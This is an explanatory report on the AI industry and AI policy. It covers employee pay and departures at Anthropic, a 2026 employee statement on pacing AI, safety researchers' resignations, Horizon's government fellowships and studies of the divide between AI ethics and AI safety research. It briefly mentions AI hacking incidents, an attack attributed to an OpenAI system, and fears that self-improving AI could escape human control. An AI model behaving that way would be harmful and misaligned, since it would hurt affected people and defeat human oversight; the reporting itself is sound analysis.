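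Employees couldn't be sure how much their shares would rise, but anyone who expected even a fraction of the eventual gain also had a financial reason to refuse Meta. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026, when the company also let current and former employees sell $5–6 billion of shares, according to the investment research site Sacra. Anthropic went public in November at $1.5 trillion. Ignoring the effect of newly issued shares, a stake worth $1 million in March 2025 was worth about $24 million by then.

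DeepMind's losses also suggest the mission is only part of the attraction. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left in the year before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic and 21% to Meta, which does not have Anthropic's reputation for caution. Current and former employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of cash offers, low morale, frustration over Google's position in the race, and the chance to own shares in a company before it went public. Zeki's researchers thought tighter publishing rules might also have made DeepMind less attractive. That would fit Stern's finding that scientists accept lower pay for the freedom to publish. SignalFire attributed Anthropic's appeal to autonomy, open debate, flexible work and the popularity of its model Claude, and did not mention safety.

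The comparison with OpenAI is the best evidence that the mission matters. Both companies could offer shares that might rise sharply when they went public. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, OpenAI offered more of its pay in shares than competitors did and let new employees own them sooner. It still seems to have lost researchers and engineers about three times as fast as Anthropic. But people may have preferred Anthropic's culture, or thought its shares would rise further, without caring much about the risk of extinction.

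Anthropic's share sale will allow a better test. Employees who can sell their shares give up less by leaving, so a high departure rate over the next year or two would suggest that money had been keeping them there.

### Who signed the July 2026 statement

*Pacing the Frontier*, the statement in which employees asked the US government to help develop ways of controlling the pace of AI, offers a rare comparison across companies. An early copy of *Pacing the Frontier* lists 1,134 signatories:

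| Employer | Signatories | Share of total | Senior signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | Chief executive, chief science officer |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | Chief scientist, chief research officer |
| Google | 191 | 17% | DeepMind's chief strategy officer |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | Meta AI's chief scientist |
| Others | 18 | 2% | Thinking Machines' chief scientist |

Anthropic had 1.6 times as many signatories as OpenAI. Calculating the rate of signing would require dependable headcounts for July 2026. But if each company's whole staff had grown since the end of 2023 as fast as Zeki's researchers and engineers, OpenAI would still have been about a third larger than Anthropic, and Anthropic's employees would have been about twice as likely to sign. A rate would mean little for Google and Meta, because most of their employees have nothing to do with frontier models. One of Google's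 signatories handles security for cloud customers in media and entertainment.

Signing was also easier at Anthropic because employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive. He signed the statement too, and in June the company had called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Across all the companies, 267 people (24%) signed anonymously, and many of them may have expected trouble if they gave their names.

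*Pacing the Frontier* begins by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better, and it asks only for the technical and governance tools that would make it possible to slow down. Signing it therefore does not reveal a belief in extinction either. The signatories' personal comments vary widely. Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher, described a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds ever better AI. John Schulman, now at Thinking Machines, wanted to establish that many people saw a possible need for coordination. Laura Weidinger of Google wanted the technology to serve the public interest.

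At least five OpenAI signatories gave job titles in pretraining, including the leader of its pretraining systems work and a technical lead for pretraining data. The chief scientists who signed oversee attempts to make models more capable. Most Anthropic signatories gave no title or just "member of technical staff", so the list cannot show how many work on capabilities there. Jacob Coxon was one who worked on capabilities.

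### Jacob Coxon

Coxon, who is 27, joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. He worked on its pretraining team, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). On 8 September he resigned and posted a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". By the next day the post had more than 115 million views.

His main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems with less and less human help. He told New York Magazine that the job had at first felt much like any other mathematical research, and that he could leave philosophy and strategy to other people. By the end he was frightened of the models his team was about to train, or at least of the generation after that. Researchers still had to supply ideas and supervise the AI closely, but he expected that future models might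 come up with equally good ideas.

A conversation with Anthropic's head of research about plans for the coming year helped Coxon decide to leave. He had assumed that society would be taking superintelligence seriously by the time it was close. But as he remembers it, some of those involved no longer expected regulation in time, and thought international cooperation even less likely. He knew he did not want to take part, so he would resign and probably tell people why, but he had no plan after that.

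He wrote that many of his colleagues at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). According to TechSpot, people at Anthropic believed that no one else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves despite the risk.

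Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but he expected the race to make it do so later. He thought that what sometimes seemed like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped to justify pressing on. He gave up a great deal of money by leaving two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, but his sacrifice was smaller than it first appears because he still owned shares in OpenAI. He criticised both companies, so those shares do not suggest that he was trying to help OpenAI.

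Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable exit or mass statement over safety at frontier companies since 2023, and cites Hubinger's support as one way it differed from the others.

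Coxon worked on capabilities for three years, became frightened while doing it, and then left without moving to a safety team, so his case does not fit a simple division between worried safety researchers and unworried capabilities researchers. His departure would have made the pretraining team look slightly calmer in a survey of Anthropic in October than in one in August, although nobody on the team had changed their mind. Hubinger had similar fears but stayed, so the two men differed in what they thought they could achieve at Anthropic, or in what they could bear to be part of.

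### Joe Benton and other safety researchers who left

Joe Benton had already left Anthropic's safety team when Coxon resigned. He had planned to explain his move to METR later, but Coxon's post prompted him to write right away. He agreed with Coxon that AI companies are on course to impose unprecedented risks, and he thought humanity might not survive the arrival of AI agents smarter than any person.

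Benton described a dilemma facing the safety researchers he knew at AI companies. They want to do what is right, but if they stop, less conscientious people will replace them, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. He did not single out Anthropic as reckless. Its models had caused incidents less serious than OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, though he attributed this partly to luck.

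His solution depends on outsiders being able to see what companies are doing. He thinks holding AI progress at its current speed could be enough of a gain, and that engineers could build the means to enforce such a limit. The plan lacks political will and legal cover for companies that might break competition law by agreeing to restrain themselves. He doubts politicians will act while a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. At METR he would help show that independent checks are possible.

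Benton, who was worried about AI, left Anthropic but stayed in safety research, so he would count as a loss in a tally of departures but not in a tally of careers. Coxon, by contrast, left capabilities work without a new job in mind.

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, had also resigned from Anthropic, posting a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Earlier departures may have been quieter because of severance agreements rather than satisfaction with the company. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critique of Anthropic on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that these agreements once barred some people from criticising Anthropic, and that the company changed course only after OpenAI drew public criticism for a similar practice.

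### Eight former employees in New York Magazine

Coxon was one of eight people who talked to New York Magazine in October 2026 about leaving OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They left in different years and for different reasons, including concerns about loss of control over AI and work with the military, and a belief that research on unemployment would go better outside a company. In 不懂经's reading, they knew about the risks when they joined, and some joined because of them, but they later lost trust in the companies and their leaders.

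Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, where he joined the superalignment team, then moved to Anthropic in 2024 and has since left. In his account, OpenAI stressed the benefits of AI and so had to play down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic stressed the risks and so needed to believe that its competitors were bad. Either belief leads a company to build a more powerful model.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had talked to people at Anthropic since it began, called this kind of reasoning moral debt. A company gains power now by doing something it admits is dangerous, and promises to use that power for good later, perhaps by lobbying for regulation. But it can keep putting off keeping that promise as long as a competitor remains in the race. He also recalled that OpenAI's leaders were good at listening to everyone's concerns, agreeing with them and then doing nothing.

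Not all eight were mainly worried about extinction. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, wanted people's working lives to change more gently. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had founded an organisation called AVERI to audit AI companies because he did not think they should assess their own work.

Several of the eight also explained why people stay. After Kokotajlo left, one researcher told him that he was nobody now and asked who would protect him. Coxon said working at a frontier company can be a way to cope with powerlessness, because watching the next model train at least feels like being involved. These are the memories of people who decided to leave, and those who stayed might describe the same meetings differently.

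### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accused the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". It concluded that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company".

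According to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #86* (2026), the Center for AI Safety led the campaign, and more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) fairly calls the signatories a rare coalition. They include Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, whom Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026) identifies with the movement to accelerate AI. Despite disagreeing about how dangerous AI is, they agree that Anthropic doesn't deserve its reputation. Some signatories also run other AI companies, including Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI.

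The complaint about safety pledges has some support. The Next Web reports that Anthropic loosened its main pledge to keep up with competitors. The company also withheld its strongest model because of the risks, but released a version less than a week before applying to go public. However, the Pentagon signed deals with rivals willing to accept fewer restrictions, which suggests that Anthropic had turned down business on principle.

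Anthropic had set out its position in September, when Coxon's resignation raised the same criticism. A spokesperson said the world would benefit if the industry adopted "a lawful, verifiable way to work together" to pace the release of powerful models, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. This is consistent with the company's call in June for an option to slow down. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research. Its answer therefore does not address the critics' main complaint, which is that it takes part in the race at all.

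Investors were not deterred. The share sale was the largest ever and raised more than $81 billion.

### Do worried employees slow a company down?

The critics' claim about employees matters here, because worried people may make a race easier to staff. Consider an engineer who thinks capabilities work at most companies is harmful and would want an extra $400,000 a year to do it. The same engineer thinks the world is safer if Anthropic stays ahead, and so would give up $100,000 a year to work on capabilities there or on safety elsewhere. The engineer has three offers:

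| Job | Pay | Value of the mission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities at a rival | $500,000 | –$400,000 | $100,000 |
| Safety at a non-profit | $300,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Capabilities at Anthropic | $500,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |

The engineer chooses Anthropic, and a rival would have to pay more than $1 million to change the engineer's mind. If Anthropic did not exist, the engineer would do safety research. In this case, the engineer's fear of AI has led to capabilities work for Anthropic, without the company paying extra. The effect is stronger when employees will accept dull jobs for the sake of the mission.

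But many of Anthropic's recruits come from OpenAI and DeepMind. If they did capabilities work there, they would probably have carried on doing it, so their move mainly changes which company is ahead. Whether Anthropic adds people to the race overall depends on how many of its capabilities staff would otherwise have refused such work, and nobody has published an estimate. Its founding also added a competitor. The Algorithmic Bridge points out that people created OpenAI to stop DeepMind from winning, then created Anthropic to stop OpenAI from winning.

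Worried employees could still make Anthropic more careful than another company would be in its place. Hubinger and Marks were free to say publicly that their employer might help cause human extinction, and colleagues who hear that from their managers may find it easier to object to a dangerous plan. Employees will also receive a special class of shares with votes on a limited set of matters. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body meant to protect the company's mission. Employees' beliefs could therefore affect how Anthropic is run, though employees could also vote to protect the value of their shares.

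So far it is hard to find a decision that worried employees clearly changed. After the hacking incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both took steps to pause training while they investigated, even though Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes. Both companies were reportedly working on more powerful models at the same time. Coxon told New York Magazine that people at Anthropic can tell each other, quite politely, that they are about to push the world towards destruction, and then end the video call.

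## Fellowships that place people in government

Governments that want to regulate AI companies need staff who understand AI, and the US government has few. Placement fellowships recruit technical experts, pay their salaries and help them find temporary jobs in government offices or think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington non-profit, runs one of the best known. More than 80 of its fellows have taken full-time posts since 2022, according to its early 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. Most of those who finish stay in policy work. It is much harder to show that they shared a view of AI risk when they applied, or that they have changed any law.

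### How a placement works

Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Applicants answer written questions, give references, interview and do a short paid work test. From January to March, successful applicants train part time and remotely, so they can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and how to write policy memos, then meet specialists over a weekend in Washington. In April and May they apply to the offices they want to join, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Most get several offers. They usually start in the summer and stay for 12 months, with the possibility of a second term. Junior fellows stay for six months and can go only to think tanks.

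The host office directs the fellow's work, but Horizon pays for it. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows people to move temporarily between the federal government and universities, state governments and other eligible organisations, according to the Office of Personnel Management's page *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. Agencies have their own rules on costs. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Mobility Program*, for example, says the organisation that benefits most should pay the larger share. By that principle, a non-profit that pays a fellow's whole salary would be the one benefiting most, which is roughly what Horizon's critics suspect.

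Horizon has raised its pay since the previous round, which it described in the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*:

| Level | Salary, 2026 cohort | Salary, 2027 cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | $75,000 | $78,000 |
| Fellow | $113,000 | $130,000 |
| Senior fellow | – | $190,000 or more |

Fellows in the 2027 cohort also get $17,000 towards benefits. Under the job-choice rule, higher pay lets Horizon recruit people with a smaller mission premium, though an engineer at a frontier company would still usually take a large pay cut.

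GovAI, a research organisation, gives people who are new to AI governance three months to work on a supervised research project, according to its *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025). It ran a similar programme in Washington from June to August 2026. GovAI's fellows leave with a piece of research and some contacts rather than the experience of a government job that Horizon's fellows get. Talos, in Brussels, is closer to Horizon because it also concentrates on placements.

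### Politico's investigation in 2023

Horizon became controversial after Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. More than a dozen fellows were working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Some worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to the majority leader on AI legislation. Another had come straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for companies that build advanced AI.

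Critics cited by Politico inferred much more from these facts. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy towards speculative dangers. She also thought licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on issues in which their funder has policy interests. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a grant, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had invested in Anthropic.

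Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, select people for their belief in long-term risks or direct them to particular congressional offices. He said Horizon was by then independent of Open Philanthropy, but did not answer when Politico asked how much of its money still came from there. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said it had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. He also argued that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden rich companies and so help their smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

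The suspicion about profit is the weakest part of the case against Horizon, because a donor who gives away the returns gains little from protecting Anthropic. But a sincere donor can still have too much influence. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobbying group paying for congressional foreign policy experts through a foundation that looked independent. He wanted full disclosure of who was behind the fellows, and that demand does not depend on anyone's motives.

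"Took over Washington" is a strong description of such a small group, and Politico's evidence is also much better on where fellows worked than on what they achieved. Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and research. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his office's fellow had helped with the licensing plan.

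### Growth, funding and the Trump administration

Horizon has grown a lot since then. Its calls mentioned more than 85 fellows and alumni in July 2025 and more than 100 a year later. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, an investigation from November 2025, counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Others had gone to the White House and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

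Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz's philanthropic organisations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, four times the original grant. At the rates Horizon advertised for 2026, that would pay about 90 fellows for a year, although Horizon also has staff and other programmes to fund. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which many rich people in technology use to make donations, has passed on millions more. Horizon told the Examiner that its many donors "span the ideological spectrum", which may be true even if most of the money comes from one couple.

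Other ways into government have closed. President Trump ended the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which had brought people with advanced degrees into the civil service since 1978, according to Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed* (2025). Agencies dismissed hundreds of its fellows or put them on leave. The administration has also dismissed hundreds of outside scientists who advised the government, as Riddle (2026) reports in *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*. With fewer alternatives, applicants probably find Horizon more attractive, and offices that have lost staff have more reason to accept a fellow whose salary they don't have to pay.

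The administration's need for AI experts grew in 2026. After new White House orders on AI security, Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* reviewed the responsible offices and found several understaffed. The main civilian cybersecurity agency had lost about a third of its staff in a year. Horizon launched an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to place experienced people in executive-branch offices as soon as possible. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists salaries from $170,000 for fellows and from $250,000 for senior fellows. The fellowship is open only to US citizens, and Horizon prefers people who have held a security clearance.

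In September 2026, senior officials began to attack effective altruism by name. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and one of its under secretaries called the movement's ideology "dangerous" (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, describes a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Horizon's early funding makes it an obvious target, and the Department of War has employed its alumni. The 2027 cohort will look for host offices in April and May, which will be an early test of whether the effective altruist label now deters those offices.

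### Where fellows go next

Horizon's figures for its fellows' careers are very high, though they have slipped a little:

| Source | Fellows who found a host | What alumni did next |
|---|---|---|
| Donor adviser's assessment, before 2025 | 100% | 100% stayed in policy or public service |
| Horizon, July 2025 | 100% | Over 90% in full-time policy or government jobs; 100% if graduate study counts |
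| Horizon, mid-2026 | Nearly 100% | Over 90% in full-time policy or government jobs |

The first row comes from Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors. Horizon has few enough alumni to track them all, so its figures may leave out a smaller share of alumni than the MATS surveys do. But like Anthropic's figures for its fellows, they don't show how long alumni stay. They also include policy work of any kind, on biotechnology as well as AI.

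As with MATS, the bigger problem is knowing what fellows would have done otherwise. Horizon picks people who have applied to work in policy, so its rate above 90% isn't comparable to the figure Founders Pledge cites for people with new doctorates in AI, fewer than 1% of whom enter government. Founders Pledge interviewed only "several" fellows. All of them felt that Horizon had affected their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on their careers.

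The set of 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships shows how people move between governance programmes, though it does not include Horizon. It records 13 links between GovAI and the Cambridge fellowship ERA, nine between GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and seven between GovAI and Talos. MATS has the same numbers of links with its three closest partners, but the dataset includes 218 MATS alumni and only 118 from GovAI. GovAI therefore has about 25 of these links per 100 alumni, compared with 13 for MATS.

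This suggests that a small group of people circulates through several governance fellowships. The pattern doesn't hold for the whole field, since 94 of the 118 GovAI alumni had done no other fellowship. The counts are also hard to reconcile, because only four of the 12 IAPS alumni in the dataset had done another fellowship. That is too few to account for nine links with GovAI unless some of the links involve people missing from the IAPS list.

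### Whether fellows share a view of AI risk

The best evidence that Horizon once looked for a particular outlook is a document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022. Politico found that the document invited applications from people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophes and in how technology would affect the distant future. It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. People can be interested in catastrophic risks without believing they are likely, but those who think the subject is nonsense would probably not have applied. Horizon later dropped the wording.

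Neither of Horizon's two most recent calls for applications mentions existential risk or effective altruism. Horizon asks for knowledge of a technology, which applicants can show through work, research or private study. Where it advertises could still affect who applies. The call for the 2026 cohort circulated among effective altruists online, while a university careers office shared the 2027 call. The training could also change fellows' views. For 2026 it covered "AI and biosecurity policy debates", which the 2027 description does not mention.

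An anonymous person close to Horizon, describing impressions from social occasions, told the Washington Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views on effective altruism and export controls, and that some are sceptical of both. Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation, so scepticism does not disqualify an applicant, but this evidence doesn't establish how common it is. Horizon could find out by asking applicants what they think of AI risk, as MATS does, and could publish the answers of those it accepts and those it rejects. Applicants might not answer frankly, though, now that senior officials treat one of the answers as unpatriotic.

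### Whether fellows have changed policy

Any effect of these fellowships on policy is most likely to show up in export controls. Many effective altruists want to limit sales of advanced chips to China, and the Examiner found two fellows whose profiles on Horizon's website mention such controls. One had supported them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. Both received offers to stay in government.

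In August 2025, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make chip companies serve American customers before foreign ones. Senators later added it to their version of the annual defence bill. Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the act.

Even if the fellow wrote the whole bill, the senator might have introduced a similar one anyway. National security hawks support export controls for reasons unrelated to effective altruism. An office that already wants such a law has good reason to choose a fellow who understands chips, so a link between the fellow and the bill could reflect that choice more than the fellow's influence.

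Horizon's matching process could help test whether fellows affect which offices propose bills. Most fellows get several offers, so some offices try to recruit a fellow and lose them to another office. Suppose ten offices try to recruit someone who knows about chip exports, and five succeed. If three of those five then propose new controls, and so do three of the five that missed out, the fellows probably made little difference to whether bills appeared. Both groups would have shown the same interest in hiring an expert, though the numbers would be small and fellows may choose the offices that are already busiest on AI. The comparison would also miss subtler effects, such as a clause that works because someone involved understood the technology.

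### Other routes into AI policy

Outside organizations commonly fund congressional staff. Zwetsloot and Levine both noted that TechCongress, a fellowship for technologists, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society, also fund fellows in Congress. TechCongress placed 15 people in its 16th cohort, in 2026, and they work on subjects including AI and export controls, according to its *Where They're Serving*. Taken strictly, Stretton's rule could keep a scientific society's fellows from working on research budgets. Horizon is more unusual in how much it has depended on one donor who has firm views on AI risk and a stake in a company that Congress might regulate.

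Some programmes avoid that problem because the government runs them. Presidential Innovation Fellows spend a year in civil service posts, most recently at ten agencies, according to GSA, which runs the programme. Fellows in other programmes stay outside government. *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes fellows there who develop proposals on subjects such as how officials should evaluate frontier models before using them.

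People can also get proposals in front of Congress without a fellowship. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND Corporation scientist whom Politico describes as a well-known effective altruist, emailed a detailed plan for licensing AI and said that about 40 congressional staff from both parties had already seen it. He stressed that the plan was not a RAND report. RAND confirmed the email's contents and added that the plan was not yet final. Alstott later testified to a Senate panel about existential risk, and Senator Mitt Romney said that the testimony there had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Politico found no evidence as clear as this that any Horizon fellow had affected a politician.

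Industry has even more direct access to government. Horizon's guide to AI security policy lists the investor Marc Andreessen and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as influential members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council's co-chair, David Sacks, reportedly stepped in to delay an earlier version of the 2026 executive order on AI. A fellow in a Senate office can advise a senator every day, but works under senior aides and cannot delay a presidential order. Critics who count only effective altruists' placements therefore risk exaggerating the group's share of the influence on AI policy.

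### What policy employers want

In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at organisations including think tanks, AI companies and government bodies. Most of the interviews were about technical work, so the findings on policy come from a minority of them. The main shortage was of people with both policy knowledge and direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how regulators get things done.

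Employers thought people had to learn much of this on the job. MATS Research concluded that placing people in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks was far more valuable than having them do policy projects in isolation. This supports Horizon's model over a purely academic fellowship, though GovAI's fellows at least work with experienced supervisors. It also suggests why people might do one governance fellowship after another, since the first may not give them the experience employers ask for.

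Across the interviews, employers most trusted references from people whose judgement they already knew. In a small field, this favours candidates who have worked with its established members, and can make a group look as if it were chosen for its ideology even if no employer asks about AI risk. A sceptic with an excellent record in another part of government may know nobody who can vouch for them.

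The interviewees also wanted good writers and speakers who could build relationships with people who disagreed with them, accept partial wins and persist through frustrating procedures. These qualities matter in most political jobs, but they would be hard to combine with the belief that only an immediate halt to AI development can prevent extinction. Some of the most frightened people may therefore do badly in policy work or avoid it.

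## AI ethics and AI safety as separate research communities

Deborah Raji's worry that Horizon's fellows would draw lawmakers away from bias and privacy is part of a longer dispute between researchers in AI ethics and AI safety. Ethics researchers study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and automated decisions that people cannot appeal. Safety researchers mostly study how to keep control of very capable systems and prevent their catastrophic misuse. Leading figures on each side openly disagree about which harms matter most, so the split is the clearest case of people with different values studying different problems. Showing that values caused it is much harder, because the groups also differ in training, methods and money.

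### What each community publishes, and where

AI safety could be defined as any research that aims to reduce harm from AI. An audit of biased hiring software would then count as safety work, though few people in the ethics or safety communities would call it that. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) finds this definition appealing but argues that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their own field.

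*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a narrower definition of safety, close to the one in AI companies' safety policies. Silva and Oduro had a language model sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. A paper counted as safety if it mainly concerned aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and as ethics if it mainly concerned harm to people and groups.

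| | Ethics | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in 2020 | 318 | 34 |
| Papers in 2025 | 1,213 | 1,282 |
| Published at one of three ethics conferences | 34% | 3% |
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 78% | 11% |
| Analyses the computations inside a model | 2% | 38% |
| Studies people | 10.5% | 1.1% |

About 42% of the ethics papers dealt with fairness and discrimination, and 23% with privacy and surveillance. Only 58 of 4,226 were mainly about labour, even though critics of AI companies often raise the treatment of workers who label training data.

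Part of the contrast comes from the sorting rules, which classify most work on social bias in language models as ethics. Silva and Oduro therefore also recorded the vocabulary of each abstract, regardless of its label. Of 254 papers about race, only three described the harm in safety terms. Safety terms were rare even when a safety measure had caused the harm. For example, several papers found that filters for toxic language work badly for speakers of African American English, and all of them presented this as an ethics problem.

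Ethics researchers have their own conferences, the best known being the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference devoted to their subject. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected ethics papers from two conferences, but had to gather many of their safety papers from the websites of 35 organisations and from individual researchers. Much of the newest safety work appears only in preprints and on forums such as LessWrong. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's drawbacks by building their own institutions, but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

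Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,550 papers and found that AI ethics and AI safety researchers both worry about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. But the two groups often want different things from the same research. An ethics researcher may want a rejected loan applicant to get an explanation they can act on, while a safety researcher may want to know whether a model's stated reasoning matches its real computations.

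AI safety also had one main donor until about 2023, when government money overtook philanthropy, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis posted on LessWrong. Jacob Metcalf, an ethics researcher at the research institute Data & Society, said in the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) that practical work on AI lacked the money, attention and coherence of the movement behind safety. Neither source compares the two communities' budgets.

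### How forums, prizes and grants shape a field

Shared funders and forums can affect which problems seem worth studying. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) argues that effective altruists, people who study existential risk, and longtermists (who give great moral weight to the distant future) have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The paper examines four of the community's activities: forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

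One account begins with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows forum debates about AI. The student takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. The forums have influenced both the student's career and their idea of what the problem with AI is.

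In this account, the activities reinforce one another. For instance, a forecast that AI will soon be dangerous gives a career adviser a reason to recommend safety research, and newcomers take a large prize for solving a particular problem as a sign that experts consider it important. Someone who learned about AI risk this way might never ask why loss of control counts as a safety problem and wrongful arrest does not.

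Ahmed told Hendrix that the team began the study in 2022 because Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund was suddenly giving the community a lot of money. Some recipients were computer science professors who used a grant to buy time off from teaching. They saw it as ordinary research money and did not look into the ideas behind it. If this account is right, funding can move people into safety research without changing their beliefs, which makes it harder to infer researchers' values from their topics.

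The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. Ahmed and colleagues wanted to describe the safety community in detail and chose not to examine AI ethics in depth. Ethics researchers also have conferences, reading lists and funders that favour some questions over others, so the study cannot show that safety is unusually closed.

Some evidence also suggests that grants don't have a strong effect. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that money and scientific attention rarely coincide. Interpretability received about 37 times as much attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. But companies pay for a lot of interpretability research through salaries, which a count of grants would leave out.

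### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the split. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed papers that were not about either subject, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

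Each paper's score was the number of safety keywords it matched divided by the total it matched from the safety and ethics lists. A paper that matched three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75. By this measure, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics and 609 were mixed. Each author also got a score, based on all their papers. The network of authors included only the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

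The main result is expressed as homophily, the share of collaborations that stay inside one community. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal work on safety, and Xia, Yan and Zoe work on ethics. Each pair within a group has written a paper together, which makes six links, and Cal has also written one with Xia. Six of the seven links are within a group, so homophily is 86%. If all six people had written with one another, homophily would be 40%, because only six of the 15 possible pairs are in the same group.

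Roytburg and Miller found homophily of 83.1% among authors. If authors from two large groups of similar size paired at random, homophily would be about 50%, so the gap looks substantial.

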